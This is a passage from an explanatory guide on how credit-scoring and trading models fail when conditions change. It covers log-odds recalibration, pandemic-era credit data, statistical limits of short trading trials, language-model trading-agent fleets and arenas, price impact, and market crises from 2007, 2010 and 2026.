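The usual repair works on the log-odds of default, which for a probability p is ln(p / (1 − p)). The lender adds the same number to every borrower's log-odds:

new log-odds = old log-odds + d

The correction adds the same number, d, to every borrower's predicted log-odds of default, choosing d so that the average prediction equals the observed default rate. In the example d is 0.524, which multiplies every borrower's predicted odds of default by 1.69. The three predictions become 3.3%, 8.2% and 19.4%, and the lender can see that lending to the high-risk group is no longer profitable. The borrowers stay in the same order of risk, so the AUC doesn't change, and no prediction can go above 100%.

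The repair works here because the odds of default rose by the same factor in every group. Suppose instead that all 300 extra defaults come from the low-risk group, perhaps because many of its members work in restaurants that have closed. The default rates are now 8%, 5% and 12.5%. The average is still 8%, so the lender calculates the same d, and the corrected model's average prediction is right again. But the model predicts 3.3% for the low-risk group, which defaults at 8%, and it leads the lender to refuse the high-risk group, which is still profitable. The AUC has dropped to 0.53, and only a new model with better inputs, such as the borrower's industry, can raise it.

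A single shift also can't correct a model whose predictions are too extreme at both ends. Fixing that requires multiplying the old log-odds by a second number, between 0 and 1, to pull the predictions closer together.

Even when the shift is the right repair, the lender needs repayment outcomes to calculate it, although payments that are 30 days late allow an early estimate. Once the shift leads the lender to refuse the high-risk group, it stops receiving repayment data on that group and can't see when the group's finances recover. Approving 200 randomly chosen applicants from the group would cost about $79,000 in expected losses. About 39 should default if the risk is still high and about 25 if it has returned to its old level, so the number of defaults would give a rough indication of whether the risk has fallen.

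### What the labels can prove

In *A Decision-Support Audit Protocol for Supervision Drift in Proxy-Labeled Credit-Risk Prediction*, Shoeibi, Shabanpour and colleagues (2026) trained three types of model on loans that LendingClub, an American online lender, made in 2013, and tested them on its 2016 loans. The default rate rose from 15.6% in the 2013 loans to 23.3% in the 2016 loans. The AUC did not fall. For logistic regression, it was 0.637 on 2013 loans kept out of training and 0.653 on the 2016 loans. But the predicted probabilities were wrong by 7 to 8 percentage points on average, and shifting the log-odds of every prediction by the same amount removed 64% to 93% of that error. The calculation used the 2016 outcomes, so it identifies the kind of error, but the lender could not have made this correction in 2016.

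To look for a change in the relationship itself, Shoeibi and colleagues trained new models on 2016 loans and compared them with the old ones on other 2016 loans. The new models' AUC was only 0.013 higher on average, which suggests that rebuilding would have gained little. To check whether this test could detect a real change, they altered the 2016 labels by a known rule and reran it. Only the strongest alteration, which changed 9.2% of the labels, stood out clearly, and only for the random forest. The test could therefore have missed a moderate change in the relationship.

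The labels also don't show why defaults rose. The public dataset leaves out loans that borrowers were still repaying when the data ended, so it includes 2016 loans that defaulted in their first year but not healthy ones with a year left to run. This may have inflated the 2016 default rate. Nobody can measure the effect, because the dataset doesn't include the length of each loan or the date the records end. A lender that treated the whole increase as real and raised its predicted default rates to match might refuse good borrowers.

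### A stressed scenario and a challenger

Recent years may contain no severe downturn, so the builder should also apply a shift taken from a past crisis. *Learned Monotone Recurrent Features in Governed Credit Scoring* (Tan, 2026) reports figures that can be used to set its size, from mortgages bought by Fannie Mae, a government-backed American company. Among loans that Tan followed for two years from their first anniversary, 1.3% of those made in 2004 fell at least 90 days behind, compared with 9.8% of those made in 2007, a shift of 2.1 in the log-odds. In the example above, this shift would raise the default rate from 5% to 27% and the loss from $3.5 million to about $19 million. It is probably too harsh for consumer loans, because the 2004 mortgages started from such a low rate. A second scenario should concentrate the extra defaults in one group of borrowers, because an even shift can't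 show whether the model's ranking of borrowers would fail.

The last step is to build a challenger, a second model that scores the same applications as the one in use but makes no decisions. The lender then has to choose between the two before it knows the outcomes. *Forecasting Out-of-Time Credit Scoring Model Risk* (Yoshida, Schiozer and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at Brazil's central bank and a Brazilian university, studies this choice for loans to small businesses. It compares a model fitted to a single bank's loans with one fitted to the loans of the whole banking system. The 48 comparisons cover five large banks, and all the others as one group, on eight dates from 2014 to 2017, a period that includes a deep recession.

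On the data used for fitting, the single-bank model's predictions had the higher correlation with defaults in 46 of the 48 comparisons. On loans from twelve months later, they had the higher correlation in only 26, so choosing the model that did better on the fitting data was hardly better than choosing at random.

Other rules did better. One chose the model that performed better on loans from the same month that were kept out of the fitting, and it was right 30 times (62.5%). The best rule was right 34 times (70.8%) and needed no outcomes for the new loans. It ran both models on those loans and treated the average of their predictions as each borrower's true probability of default. It then simulated defaults 1,000 times and chose the model whose predictions correlated better with them. The best rule's 34 correct choices are clearly better than chance, but too close to 30 to rank the two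 rules with confidence, especially since the same banks appear repeatedly. The simulation would also mislead if both models were wrong in the same way.

Testing on held-out loans from the same month takes little effort, and it revealed the worst failures. On two of the eight dates, the single-bank model for one bank had a correlation more than 40% lower on these loans than on the data used to fit it.

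### A regulatory shock in China

*How Do Machine Learning and Non-Traditional Data Affect Credit Scoring?* (Gambacorta, Huang and colleagues, 2019) follows about 344,000 personal loans through a sudden change in the supply of credit. An anonymous Chinese online lender made the loans between May and September 2017, and the researchers had repayment records up to October 2018. On 17 November 2017, China's central bank published draft rules that cut off much of the funding for such lenders. Regulators also capped yearly interest at 36%, including fees. Borrowers who had been replacing one loan with another could no longer do so. The lender's default rate rose three percentage points by the end of December and took about a year to return to its earlier level.

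The study compared three ways of predicting default. The lender's score came from decision trees and used 20 variables, chosen from about 300. Thirteen were traditional variables describing credit cards and bank accounts, and seven were non-traditional, such as phone calls and spending on the shopping site Taobao. The other two methods were logistic regressions, one using only the 13 traditional variables and the other using all 20. Over the whole period, the AUC was 0.639 for the lender's score, 0.594 for the regression on 13 variables and 0.607 for the regression on all 20.

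Before the shock, the lender's score and the regression on all the data did about equally well, and the regression on traditional data did worse, so most of the score's lead over the traditional model came from non-traditional data. After the shock all three got worse, but the lender's score declined the least, and most of its lead now came from machine learning. The two regressions also rated people who defaulted just after the shock as slightly safer than those who defaulted just before it. The median predicted probability of default for the later group was 0.4 points lower with traditional data and 0.6 points lower with all the data. The lender's score did not change significantly between the two groups.

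The comparison between the lender's score and the two regressions is uneven. Gambacorta and colleagues fitted the regressions to the same loans on which they tested them, while the lender had built its score beforehand. The lender had also used the score to decide whom to approve, so borrowers with low scores are missing, which makes any score look weaker. The score outperformed the regressions despite these two disadvantages. However, the lender had trained it on more data, and its staff had used their own experience in building it. The researchers made the comparison more even by refitting the regressions to 10,000 customers from 2015 and 2016, and the score's lead still widened after the shock.

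All the loans were made before the shock, so the study measures how well each model ranked existing borrowers as conditions worsened. It doesn't show how the models would have handled people who applied afterwards. It also covers only one lender and one shock, which faded within a year.

### How pandemic relief hid risk

Credit records became unreliable during the pandemic. Unemployment in the United States rose sharply in 2020, yet Federal Reserve researchers (2021) found that late payments on mortgages and car loans fell. Government payments helped, as did forbearance, which lets borrowers skip payments for a while. Under the CARES Act, the relief law of March 2020, credit reports generally showed borrowers in forbearance as up to date.

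This distorts both the outcomes a credit model is trained on and the inputs it uses. Suppose a borrower loses a job in April 2020, stops paying and appears in the data as a success. A model trained on that record learns that similar borrowers are safe. The borrower's credit score may also rise, and the next lender relies on it. Surane's *Fed: Almighty credit score isn't as reliable POST-COVID* reports that scores rose by an average of 14 points for homeowners who took mortgage forbearance and by 7 for those who did not. Insurance Journal's *Fed Warns Credit Scores ‘May Lose Some Power’ After Covid* (2021) reported that about 8% of borrowers were already behind on their mortgages when they entered forbearance, and that most borrowers who took relief appeared as current afterwards.

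Another Federal Reserve (2021) note concluded that forbearance had probably made recent payment history a weaker signal and had moved many people out of the subprime category. Scores also rose because people spent less and owed less on their cards, whether or not they had become better risks.

The effects lasted for years. Late payments on car loans and credit cards began to rise in the second half of 2021 and had passed their pre-pandemic level by the third quarter of 2023 (Driscoll, Flagg and colleagues, *The Effects of Credit Score Migration*, 2024). The government paused federal student loan payments and marked every overdue loan as current, which pushed the recorded rate of late payment below 1%. Liberty Street Economics (2025), a New York Fed blog, estimated that more than nine million student borrowers would see their scores fall significantly when late payments reappeared on credit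 reports in the first half of 2025. A lender that approved one of these borrowers in 2023 was using a score that left out a known debt problem.

The direction of the error depends on the dataset. Fannie Mae's mortgage records generally kept counting missed payments, even under forbearance, so its recorded defaults jumped in 2020 while credit reports improved. Before training on data from 2020 or 2021, a model builder should find out how each source recorded skipped payments.

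### Correcting the pandemic years

Most lenders either dropped 2020 and 2021 from their data or left them in uncorrected, according to Breeden (2025), in *Normalizing Pandemic Data for Credit Scoring*. Breeden's alternative first splits the risk of default in any month into three parts:

log-odds of default = F(age of the loan) + G(date of lending) + H(calendar month)

F describes how risk changes over a loan's life, G describes how good the loans made on each date were, and H describes how much each month raised or lowered the risk of all loans. A loan defaults here when it first falls 60 days behind. The three parts overlap because a loan's age is the current date minus the lending date, so the data alone don't show which part a steady trend belongs to. Breeden assumes H has no long-run trend, which is reasonable for data that include more than one recession.

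The second step holds F and H fixed and fits the credit score, which then only has to measure differences in risk between borrowers with the same loan age in the same month. H serves the same purpose as d in the earlier example, but has a separate value for every month.

Breeden tested this on fixed-rate, 30-year mortgages that Fannie Mae bought. Breeden trained models on two-year periods between 2016 and 2023, tested each model on the other periods, and scored them by the Gini coefficient, which is twice the AUC minus one, so 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The correction raised the Gini of logistic regression models tested on 2020–2021 by about 0.28 on average. Results were similar on Freddie Mac mortgages, which were not used to fit the models.

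That gain probably reflects little improvement in picking borrowers. The tests used the actual value of H for each month, which no lender knows in advance, and monthly defaults varied greatly in 2020 and 2021. A prediction that includes H can rank loans in a bad month as riskier than loans in a quiet one without distinguishing between borrowers in the same month, which is the pooling problem again. The results support this reading, because a logistic regression trained on 2016–2017, with no pandemic data to correct, improved just as much on 2020–2021, from 0.46 to 0.73.

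A fairer test is to train on the pandemic years and predict a later period. The years 2022–2023 suit this best, because the correction hardly changed the results there for models trained on other years. In Breeden's draft of March 2025, the Gini coefficients on 2022–2023 were:

| Model | Trained on 2020–2021, uncorrected | Trained on 2020–2021, corrected | Trained on 2022–2023 itself, uncorrected |
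|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.56 |
| Boosted trees | 0.42 | 0.52 | 0.58 |

The correction recovered more than half of what the boosted trees had lost but did not help the logistic regression, which had lost much less. The method therefore looks worthwhile for a lender that wants to train a flexible model on pandemic data. Breeden also argues that corrected models built on the pandemic years beat models built on each of the other periods, but the logistic results for Fannie Mae suggest the opposite. A corrected model trained on 2020–2021 scored 0.59, 0.53 and 0.50 on the other three periods, while models trained on those periods scored 0.65, 0.60 and 0.54.

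The method also gives every borrower the same adjustment in a given month. Forbearance did not reach everyone equally, so the corrected data can still make the people who used it look safer or riskier than they are.

### Giving the model economic data

If a change in the economy moves default rates, a builder might add economic figures to the model's inputs. Tan tested this by adding the unemployment rate and the yearly change in house prices as ordinary inputs to XGBoost, training on Fannie Mae mortgages issued up to 2005 and testing on those issued from 2007 to 2009. The added inputs lowered the AUC on the crisis loans by 0.002. They raised it by 0.017 when the training and test loans came from the same mix of years.

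Decision trees are a poor tool for making predictions in new economic conditions. They split data at thresholds found in training, when unemployment was between 4.4% and 5.6% and house prices were rising. In the test period, unemployment reached 10% and house prices fell by 13% in a year. A tree treats 10% unemployment the same as 5.6%, the highest rate in its training data.

Tan's other design uses the economic figures to change how the model reads a borrower's payment history. In simplified form, it keeps a running total of payment trouble:

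trouble(t) = a(z) · trouble(t−1) + c(z) · new trouble(t)

z stands for the economic figures, a(z) sets how slowly old problems fade, and c(z) sets how much a new one counts. The model is built so that more trouble can never lower the risk score, which banks' model reviewers usually require. A second learned component tracks the worst trouble so far.

This version, which uses economic figures, raised the AUC on the crisis loans by 0.015 to 0.021, from a baseline of 0.857, and on Freddie Mac mortgages by 0.006 to 0.013. The same design without those figures gained almost nothing, and one that used the calendar date instead did worse than the model with nothing added. With a single run of the final model, the effect ranged from −0.011 to +0.018, and it became steady only when Tan averaged five runs.

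The model mostly gained the ability to tell bad years of lending from better ones. Tan found no clear improvement in ranking borrowers from the same year. Telling years apart is still useful because it supplies part of the shift in log-odds before any defaults arrive. A lender that waits to recalibrate needs outcomes from the crisis, and in this test those came two years after the model scored the loans.

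The financial gain was modest. A lender that used the new score to accept the safest 80% of the crisis loans would have avoided 9 to 21 defaults per 10,000 loans accepted. The new score had no clear benefit at 90% acceptance. These approval decisions are hypothetical, because the loans were already a year old when the model scored them.

The approach also needs some economic variety in its training data. Training only on loans from 2004 reduced the gain to between 0.004 and 0.009. The approach also helps less when an economic shock doesn't lead to recorded defaults. Tan trained on loans from 2015–2016 and tested on loans from 2020–2021, leaving out the years between because their outcomes extended into the pandemic. The gain was 0.004 to 0.005 for Fannie Mae and unclear for Freddie Mac.

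In *From Crisis to Algorithm*, Noriega, Rivera and colleagues (2025) reached a more favourable view of outside data as plain inputs. They used 367,000 loans that a Peruvian lender made between January 2020 and September 2023, and added data on Covid deaths, weather and protests to the borrowers' own details. Models with these inputs predicted late payment better, and past Covid deaths were the strongest single predictor. But the loans all come from years of repeated crisis, so the models were trained on conditions similar to those they had to predict. This resembles Tan's test with mixed years, where plain inputs also helped.

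### Do complex models lose more when conditions change?

Studies give conflicting evidence on the common worry that a flexible model fits the details of one period and fails in the next, while a simple model only gets somewhat worse. They conflict partly because they change different things.

Logistic regression and tree-based models do about equally well when conditions change moderately. In *A Functional Representation of Credit Behavior for Probability of Default Modeling*, Brunholm, Højgaard and colleagues (2026) built models on 2017–2019 data from about 130,000 customers of Nykredit, a Danish lender, then applied them unchanged to about 177,000 customers from 2021–2024. The AUC fell from 0.890 to 0.882 for logistic regression and from 0.894 to 0.885 for XGBoost. In the LendingClub audit, neither logistic regression nor the tree-based models lost any ranking ability between 2013 and 2016.

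Flexible models did worse when their training data were unusual. Boosted trees trained on uncorrected pandemic mortgages did much worse than logistic regression on later loans. They also did worse than trees trained on those later years, but that comparison exaggerates the loss because models look best when tested on the period they were trained on. Consistent with this, Kiefer and Mayock found that varied training data made logistic regression more stable but did little for a random forest. Tan found that learned summaries of payment history, used without the economic figures, helped or hurt on the crisis loans depending only on the random seed.

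The Chinese study is the best evidence on the other side. Its decision-tree score held up better than logistic regression through a real shock, but it was also trained on more data, so the type of model may not be the reason.

A flexible model seems to be a risk mainly when its training period was distorted or the new conditions lie outside anything in that period. Otherwise, flexibility makes little difference. At Nykredit, XGBoost scored 0.003 higher than logistic regression on later data, while giving a logistic-type model the daily movements in customers' accounts instead of month-end figures raised its score by 0.008. A lender with a limited budget would probably gain more from better data than from a more complex model. A plain logistic regression makes a good challenger because its failures are easier to trace.

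## Putting a system into live use and scaling it up

A trading model that has done well on past data has not yet been tested on live orders. Traders usually start it in a paper account, which trades simulated money at live prices, then give it a small amount of real money and increase that amount in steps. Lenders do something similar when they run a new model, called a challenger, alongside the current one and later let it decide a small share of applications.

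A paper (simulated) account can show whether data arrive on time and whether the software sends the model's orders correctly, but not what those orders would have cost. The paper accounts that Barton and colleagues ran in summer 2026 filled every order at the current market price and closed failing positions about twice as late as the real exchange would have. A small real account adds real fills, fees and margin calls, but its orders are too small to move the price, so the cost of moving it appears only as the account grows.

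### How long a trial has to run

Lo (2002), in *The Statistics of Sharpe Ratios*, worked out how accurately a track record measures the Sharpe ratio. If returns are independent and normally distributed, the standard error is

√((1 + SR²/2) / n)

where SR is the Sharpe ratio per period and n is the number of periods. For daily returns SR² is tiny, which gives the same rule as for a backtest: the standard error of the yearly ratio is about 1/√years. A strategy with no edge at all will produce results in these ranges:

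| Length of trial | Standard error of the yearly Sharpe ratio | Range that covers 95% of results |
|---|---|---|
| 2 weeks | 5.0 | −10 to 10 |
| 2 months | 2.4 | −5 to 5 |
| 6 months | 1.4 | −3 to 3 |
| 1 year | 1.0 | −2 to 2 |
| 4 years | 0.5 | −1 to 1 |

A strategy with a true yearly Sharpe ratio of 1, which is very good, needs about four years before its expected result is two standard errors above zero. Even then it has only a 50% chance of passing a two-standard-error test, because the measured ratio is as likely to fall below the true one as above it. Raising that chance to 80% takes about eight years. *How to Use the Sharpe Ratio*, by López de Prado, Lipton and Zoonekynd, lists overlooking this problem among five common errors in reading Sharpe ratios.

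Strategies that earn small, steady gains and occasionally lose a lot need even longer. With monthly returns, a skewness of −2 and a kurtosis of 10, they need seven years instead of four. Lo also showed that multiplying a monthly Sharpe ratio by √12 does not generally give the yearly ratio, because the calculation assumes that one month's return is unrelated to the next.

Few trials last anywhere near this long. The Los Angeles Times' *AI day traders seemed like the future. Then the losses started* (2026) describes a software engineer who trained an agent on his own trading rules and gave it $100,000 of simulated money. The agent returned about 7% in 30 days, while the S&P 500 returned roughly 4.5%. If the difference between their returns has a volatility of 15% a year, which is modest for an account pushed towards riskier trades, its standard error over a month is 4.3 percentage points. An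 agent with no edge would then beat the index by 2.5 points or more about 28% of the time.

Barton and colleagues measured this kind of luck. Groups of agents with identical instructions ended about $3,500 apart. In another comparison, identical agents run 15 minutes apart had results of −$88 and +$21.

Short trials are much better at finding operating faults, because the chance of seeing one depends on the number of orders, not the number of years. A fault that affects 1% of orders has a 95% chance of turning up at least once in 300 orders. In one 48-hour window on Barton and colleagues' platform, a software error left 24 of 35 new positions without the order meant to limit their losses. In another test, 14.9% of the agents' requests to their tools failed while the software reported that the messages had gone through. One agent opened 31 of its 32 positions under instructions that no longer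 existed, and was still citing them three weeks after their deletion.

### Two fleets of language-model agents

The two fleets had the same designers and similar controls. Users set five dials, each from 1 to 5, for trading activity, risk, trade size, holding style and diversification, and could add written instructions.

The first fleet, DX Terminal Pro, ran for 21 days from 26 February 2026. Users funded 3,505 accounts with real cryptocurrency, and a single model, Alibaba's Qwen3-235B, traded 12 memecoins (tokens with no business behind them). Each purchase or sale cost 2.3%, so a token had to rise about 4.8% before selling it made a profit. Only 16.2% of accounts made money, and the median account lost about half its value. Users as a group withdrew 92% of what they had deposited, so the larger accounts must have lost a smaller share of their money. The high fee and a rule that periodically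 eliminated the weakest token make this a harsh test of any trader.

The later platform, DXAP, opened in June and is closer to ordinary trading. Between 91 and 117 agents were active at a time, trading perpetual futures, which are bets on a price with no expiry date. Most agents had $10,000 of simulated money. By 26 July the fleet had lost $217,000 after fees and $148,000 before fees, so fees explain about a third of the loss.

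Barton and colleagues compared the agents with 1,961 human traders on the same exchange:

| | Agents | Retail traders |
|---|---|---|
| Completed trades that made money (4 days) | 41% | 50% |
| Median holding time (4 days) | 2.05 hours | 2.18 hours |
| Accounts ahead over the week | 15% | 53% |
| Share of trades betting on a rise | 78% | 60% |

The gap in winning trades is weaker evidence than it looks. The sample is 353 agent trades over four days, and trades opened on the same day are exposed to the same market moves. Barton and colleagues estimate that treating trades as independent understates the uncertainty by a factor of about 2.5. With that correction, the nine-point gap is only about 1.4 standard errors. The human traders also came from a leaderboard and risked real money. The fleet's seven-week loss is stronger evidence that the agents had no edge.

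The software around the model explains much of what the agents did. Each agent saw a list of nine coins, the top three each by gains, losses and trading volume. Those coins received 46.5% of new positions, compared with 8.9% if agents had chosen at random. The coin ranked third for gains attracted 1.75 times as many positions as the fourth, which was not on the list. This is the study's best causal evidence that the list influenced agents' choices, because little else changes between those two ranks.

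Forced closures were also concentrated among agents with particular settings. Agents with a momentum style (buying what has recently risen) and the highest trading activity held about 11% of positions but accounted for 128 of the 205 forced closures. Momentum agents on lower activity settings held 411 positions and had no forced closures.

Written warnings did not help. The designers told agents to calculate how far the price could move before the exchange closed the position. Agents did so for 45% of new positions but did not make those positions any smaller. The exchange closed 5.8% of the positions with a stated distance, compared with 1.2% of the others. In a replay of past positions, automatic orders to close each position at a 2% loss or a 4% gain would have improved the average result by 0.39%. That is a large gain, but even the best of 16 exit rules still lost slightly on average.

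A stronger model may not help either, at least over a few hours. Barton and colleagues replayed 416 recorded situations with two Qwen3.7 models and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and found no measurable difference in the quality of their decisions. The replay cost $8.25 with one of the Qwen models and $203.61 with Claude.

### A paper account that beat the index

Jia, Yu and colleagues (2026) report a much better result in *Inside the Trading Loop*. Their paper-trading account gained 34.5% between 11 March and 28 August 2026, while a fund that tracks the S&P 500 gained 14.4%. However, the account had a drawdown of 26.8%, compared with 6.3% for the fund, and a lower Sharpe ratio. An investor who borrowed to hold about 2.4 times as much of the fund would have earned roughly the same return, before interest, with a drawdown of about 15%.

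The strategy aims to hold ten stocks with the strongest returns over the previous one and three months. It built most of its lead in the spring rally and lost much of it in the summer. Those few months cover one good period for momentum and the start of a bad one, so they can't show whether the strategy is profitable over a full cycle.

The account also provides no evidence about language models, because fixed rules replaced the full design's two language-model analysts, one for company news and one for the economy, throughout the recorded period. When the researchers later tested the analysts in simulations, the economic analyst recommended the same 5% cash reserve on nearly every date. Holding 5% in cash without using a model gave about the same return.

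The account was still worth running, because it exposed errors in the simulation. A reconstruction of the strategy returned 25.8 percentage points more than the paper account over the same dates, partly because the account had a gap with no filled orders and kept remnants of old positions. The trading rules also changed during the period, with early versions able to borrow money and the last one not, so the 34.5% is the combined record of several systems. A builder who wants to judge one system should keep its rules fixed and start a new record after every change.

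### Live arenas

Public live-trading contests test models on prices that cannot have been in their training data, but most are too short to measure skill. In the first Alpha Arena, run by the startup Nof1, six models each traded cryptocurrency with $10,000 for just over two weeks. Protos' *LLM crypto trading contest finds LLMs can't trade crypto* reports that Qwen3 Max and DeepSeek had doubled their money by 27 October 2025. A week later, Qwen3 Max finished with a gain of 22% and DeepSeek with 5%, while the other four models had lost between 31% and 63%. Qwen paid $1,654 in fees, more than 16% of its starting capital.

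In a later round, eight models traded American technology stocks in four two-week contests and together lost about a third of their money, according to Bloomberg's *AI bots auditioning for Wall Street trading are mostly losing money*. Only 6 of the 32 results were profitable. One blog tracked 11 arenas and found that at least one model made money in each, but the median model made money in only two. A profitable winner is poor evidence of skill, because if each of eight models has a one-in-five chance of making money by luck, at least one will do so 83% of the time.

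In *When Agents Trade*, Qian, Peng and colleagues (2025) ran four agent designs with five language models on two stocks and two cryptocurrencies in August and September 2025. Tesla rose 46.9% in those two months and no agent earned more, which does not support their conclusion that the agents can consistently beat buying and holding. Holding Tesla had an annualized Sharpe ratio of 6.0, which is 2.4 standard errors above zero. That is statistically significant by the usual test, yet nobody expects Tesla to have a ratio of 6 over the long run.

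They also found that the agent's design mattered more than the language model it used. One design, HedgeFundAgent, produced identical results with all five models on every asset, including a 29.2% loss on Tesla. Its volatility on Tesla matched the stock's own, so it was probably betting against the stock every day. A design that always makes the same bet will perform much the same with any model, so the comparison doesn't show how much a better model could add to a more flexible design.

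Success in one contest also fails to carry over to others. DeepSeek made money in the first Alpha Arena but had one of the larger losses among the ten models in *Who Is the Best AI FX Trader?*, a six-week currency-trading test by Jiang, Li and colleagues. *LiveTradeBench* (2025), a 50-day live test on shares and prediction markets, found that agents strong in one market were not strong in the other. Contests also tend to be short, and ThinkAdvisor (2026) suggests this may be because the models mostly lose money. If so, the public record leaves out what the losing systems did next.

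### The cost of the system's own orders

A strategy's own price impact limits how far it can grow. Sato and Kanazawa (2024), in *Does the square-root price impact law belong to the strict universal scalings?*, tested the square-root rule that backtests often use to estimate this impact, with records of every account's orders on the Tokyo Stock Exchange over almost eight years. They treated a run of orders in the same direction from one trader as a single large order and fitted

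price impact = c × daily volatility × (order size / daily volume)^δ

Across 2,299 sets of stock data, δ averaged 0.489, or 0.5 after correcting for a small bias in the method, and c averaged 0.842. Earlier studies cited in *Anomalous price impact and the critical nature of liquidity in financial markets* (2011) had less complete data and found δ values from about 0.5 in Madrid to 0.7 in London.

Suppose a strategy expects to gain 0.5% on a stock with 2% daily volatility and $200 million of daily trading. Because the price moves gradually as the order fills, the trader pays about two-thirds of the final impact on average, and pays it again when selling. The results are:

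| Order | Final price impact | Cost of buying and selling | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| $200,000 | 0.05% | 0.07% | $860 |
| $2 million | 0.17% | 0.22% | $5,500 |
| $4.4 million | 0.25% | 0.33% | $7,300 |
| $9.9 million | 0.37% | 0.50% | $0 |
| $20 million | 0.53% | 0.71% | −$42,000 |

Profit peaks at a trade size of $4.4 million, where impact takes two-thirds of the expected gain. An investor who saw the results of the $200,000 trades and traded 100 times as much would lose money even if the market did not change.

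If volatility doubles while volume and the expected gain stay the same, the break-even size falls from $9.9 million to $2.5 million. The value of c is also uncertain. When Sato and Kanazawa grouped their data by trader instead of by stock, c averaged 1.5, which would put the break-even size at about $3.1 million at the original volatility.

Splitting an order into pieces does not avoid the cost. *The "double" square-root law* (2025), which also uses Tokyo data, found that the square-root rule holds even for the individual pieces. It argues that the impact comes mechanically from the orders themselves, not from information other traders see in them. If that is right, even a firm trading on a signal nobody else knows pays the cost.

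A firm can measure its impact much faster than its skill. If an order takes an hour to fill, the stock in this example moves by about 0.8% in that time for unrelated reasons. An average impact of 0.17% is two standard errors above zero after about 90 orders. It makes sense to increase a live system's size in steps and check at each step whether the measured cost matches the forecast.

### Signals that fade

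The expected gain also shrinks as other investors find the same signal. In *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?* (2016), R. David McLean and Jeffrey Pontiff followed 97 published signals for American shares. Returns were 26% lower after the original study's data ended and 58% lower after publication. Some of the first drop reflects signals that had worked by luck in the original data. The further drop after publication probably comes mostly from investors trading on the signals.

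In *What Happened to the Quants in August 2007?*, Amir Khandani and Andrew Lo (2007) simulated a simple strategy that each day buys the shares that did worst the day before and bets against those that did best. Before trading costs, its average daily return fell from 1.38% in 1995 to 0.44% in 2000 and 0.13% in 2007. To match the 2000 return in 2007, a fund using this strategy needed positions about 3.4 times as large for each dollar of its own money. Firms that borrow to make up for a weakening signal therefore tend to have their largest positions when the signal is weakest and the most competitors hold the same shares.

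### August 2007

On Tuesday 7 August 2007, many funds that used computer models to buy some shares and bet against others began losing heavily. There was little warning in the market as a whole, and the S&P 500 rose that day and the next. Khandani and Lo's simulated strategy lost 6.85% over three days, then regained 5.92% on the Friday. A fund holding $4 of shares and $4 of bets against shares for each dollar of capital, which Khandani and Lo considered typical at the time, would have lost about 27% of its capital by Thursday evening.

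Their explanation is that at least one large fund had to sell quickly, perhaps to raise cash for losses on mortgage investments. Its sales lowered the prices of the shares it owned, and it raised the prices of the shares it had bet against by buying them to close those bets. Funds with similar positions then lost money on both groups of shares. Some cut their own positions to stay within their risk limits, which pushed both groups of prices further in the directions they were already moving. A fund that sold everything on Thursday missed the rebound.

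Khandani and Lo had no records of any fund's trades, so they inferred forced selling from the pattern of returns in their simulation. The quick rebound supports their inference, because bad news about the companies would have kept prices down for longer, whereas the effect of forced selling fades when the selling stops. This was a feedback shift, so no backtest on earlier years could have revealed the danger.

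### The flash crash of May 2010

Automated systems can also react to each other within seconds. The following account comes from *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), a report by staff of two American regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission.

At 2:32 p.m. that day, in an already volatile market, a large investor started a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500, worth about $4.1 billion. The program was set to sell at 9% of the volume traded over the previous minute, regardless of price or time. The sale took about 20 minutes, whereas an earlier sale of similar size had taken the same investor more than five hours.

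High-frequency firms bought many of the first contracts and then began selling them, largely to one another, to limit their risk. In one 14-second stretch they traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their combined holdings. This trading raised the volume, so the program sold faster, although few new buyers had arrived. Standing offers to buy the futures fell to less than 1% of their morning level. At 2:45 the exchange's automatic safeguard paused trading for five seconds, and the price began to recover.

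The damage spread to individual shares as many automated traders stopped quoting or widened the gap between their buying and selling prices. More than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices at least 60% above or below their levels a few minutes earlier, some at a penny a share.

The selling program does not fully explain the crash. In 2015 American prosecutors charged Navinder Sarao, a trader in London, with manipulating the same futures market, including on the day of the crash, by placing large orders he intended to cancel. He pleaded guilty in 2016. The program's rule was still faulty, because volume is a poor measure of how much a market can absorb when much of it consists of the same contracts changing hands repeatedly. A minimum price or a maximum selling speed would have slowed the sale.

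### Crowding in 2026

In October and November 2026, hedge funds went through a smaller version of August 2007. Hindustan Times' *Lessons from a miserable month for hedge funds* describes large funds that divide their money among many independent teams. Many of these funds make a team start selling after it loses 5% of its capital and may close it after 7.5%. A team that holds $5 of positions for each dollar of capital reaches the 5% limit when those positions fall by 1%.

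Technology shares fell sharply in October, and many teams reached their limits at the same time. On 5 November, after shares fell sharply again, the average fund of this type lost 1.4% in a day, according to Goldman Sachs estimates in The Business Times' *Tech sell-off wipes out hedge fund gains, prompting layoffs and risk cuts* (2026). The research firm PivotalPath found that the holdings of the ten largest such funds overlapped heavily, and that the overlap was growing. A fund's own tests can easily miss this, since its teams may look independent for years and then lose money together. The week of 16–20 November was the industry's worst since April 2025, with losses of more than 3%, according to L'Agefi's *Les hedge funds ont vécu leur pire semaine depuis avril 2025* (2026).

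This episode supports the link between loss limits and simultaneous selling, but not the claim that the selling caused the market's fall. By 5 November the funds had sold so much that they had little left to sell, and UBS data show heavier selling on six days in the previous month. Much of the trading was also done by people, not automated systems.

The best measurements of crowding among AI agents come from DX Terminal Pro, where every account used the same model and saw the same kind of screen. During the rush into one token on 1 March, agents made up to 441 purchases a minute, compared with an average of about ten trades a minute over the whole event. When agents left another token, the median gap between their 438 sales was 9.5 seconds. The average overlap between two accounts' holdings rose from 0.30 to 0.47, where 1 means identical tokens. Some of that increase probably occurred because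 the organisers kept removing tokens, which left fewer to choose from.

### The European Central Bank's experiments

Danielsson (2024) argues from a theoretical model that AI systems that use the same data and act at high speed make financial crises faster and more severe. In a European Central Bank working paper, *Ex Machina*, Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues tested how two kinds of AI behave when each investor's best choice depends on what the others do.

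In their game, 50 investors each own a share in a fund, and 30 of them can withdraw early. Withdrawing pays 1. Staying pays

2θ × (50 − 1.25W) / (50 − W)

where θ measures the strength of the economy from 0 to 1, and W is the number of investors who withdraw. The 1.25 means the fund must sell $1.25 of assets to pay out $1, so every withdrawal hurts those who stay. At θ = 0.6, staying pays 1.2 if nobody leaves, exactly 1 if 20 others leave, and less than 1 if more do. Below θ = 0.5 everyone should withdraw, and above 0.77 everyone should stay. In between, the best choice depends on what an investor expects from the rest.

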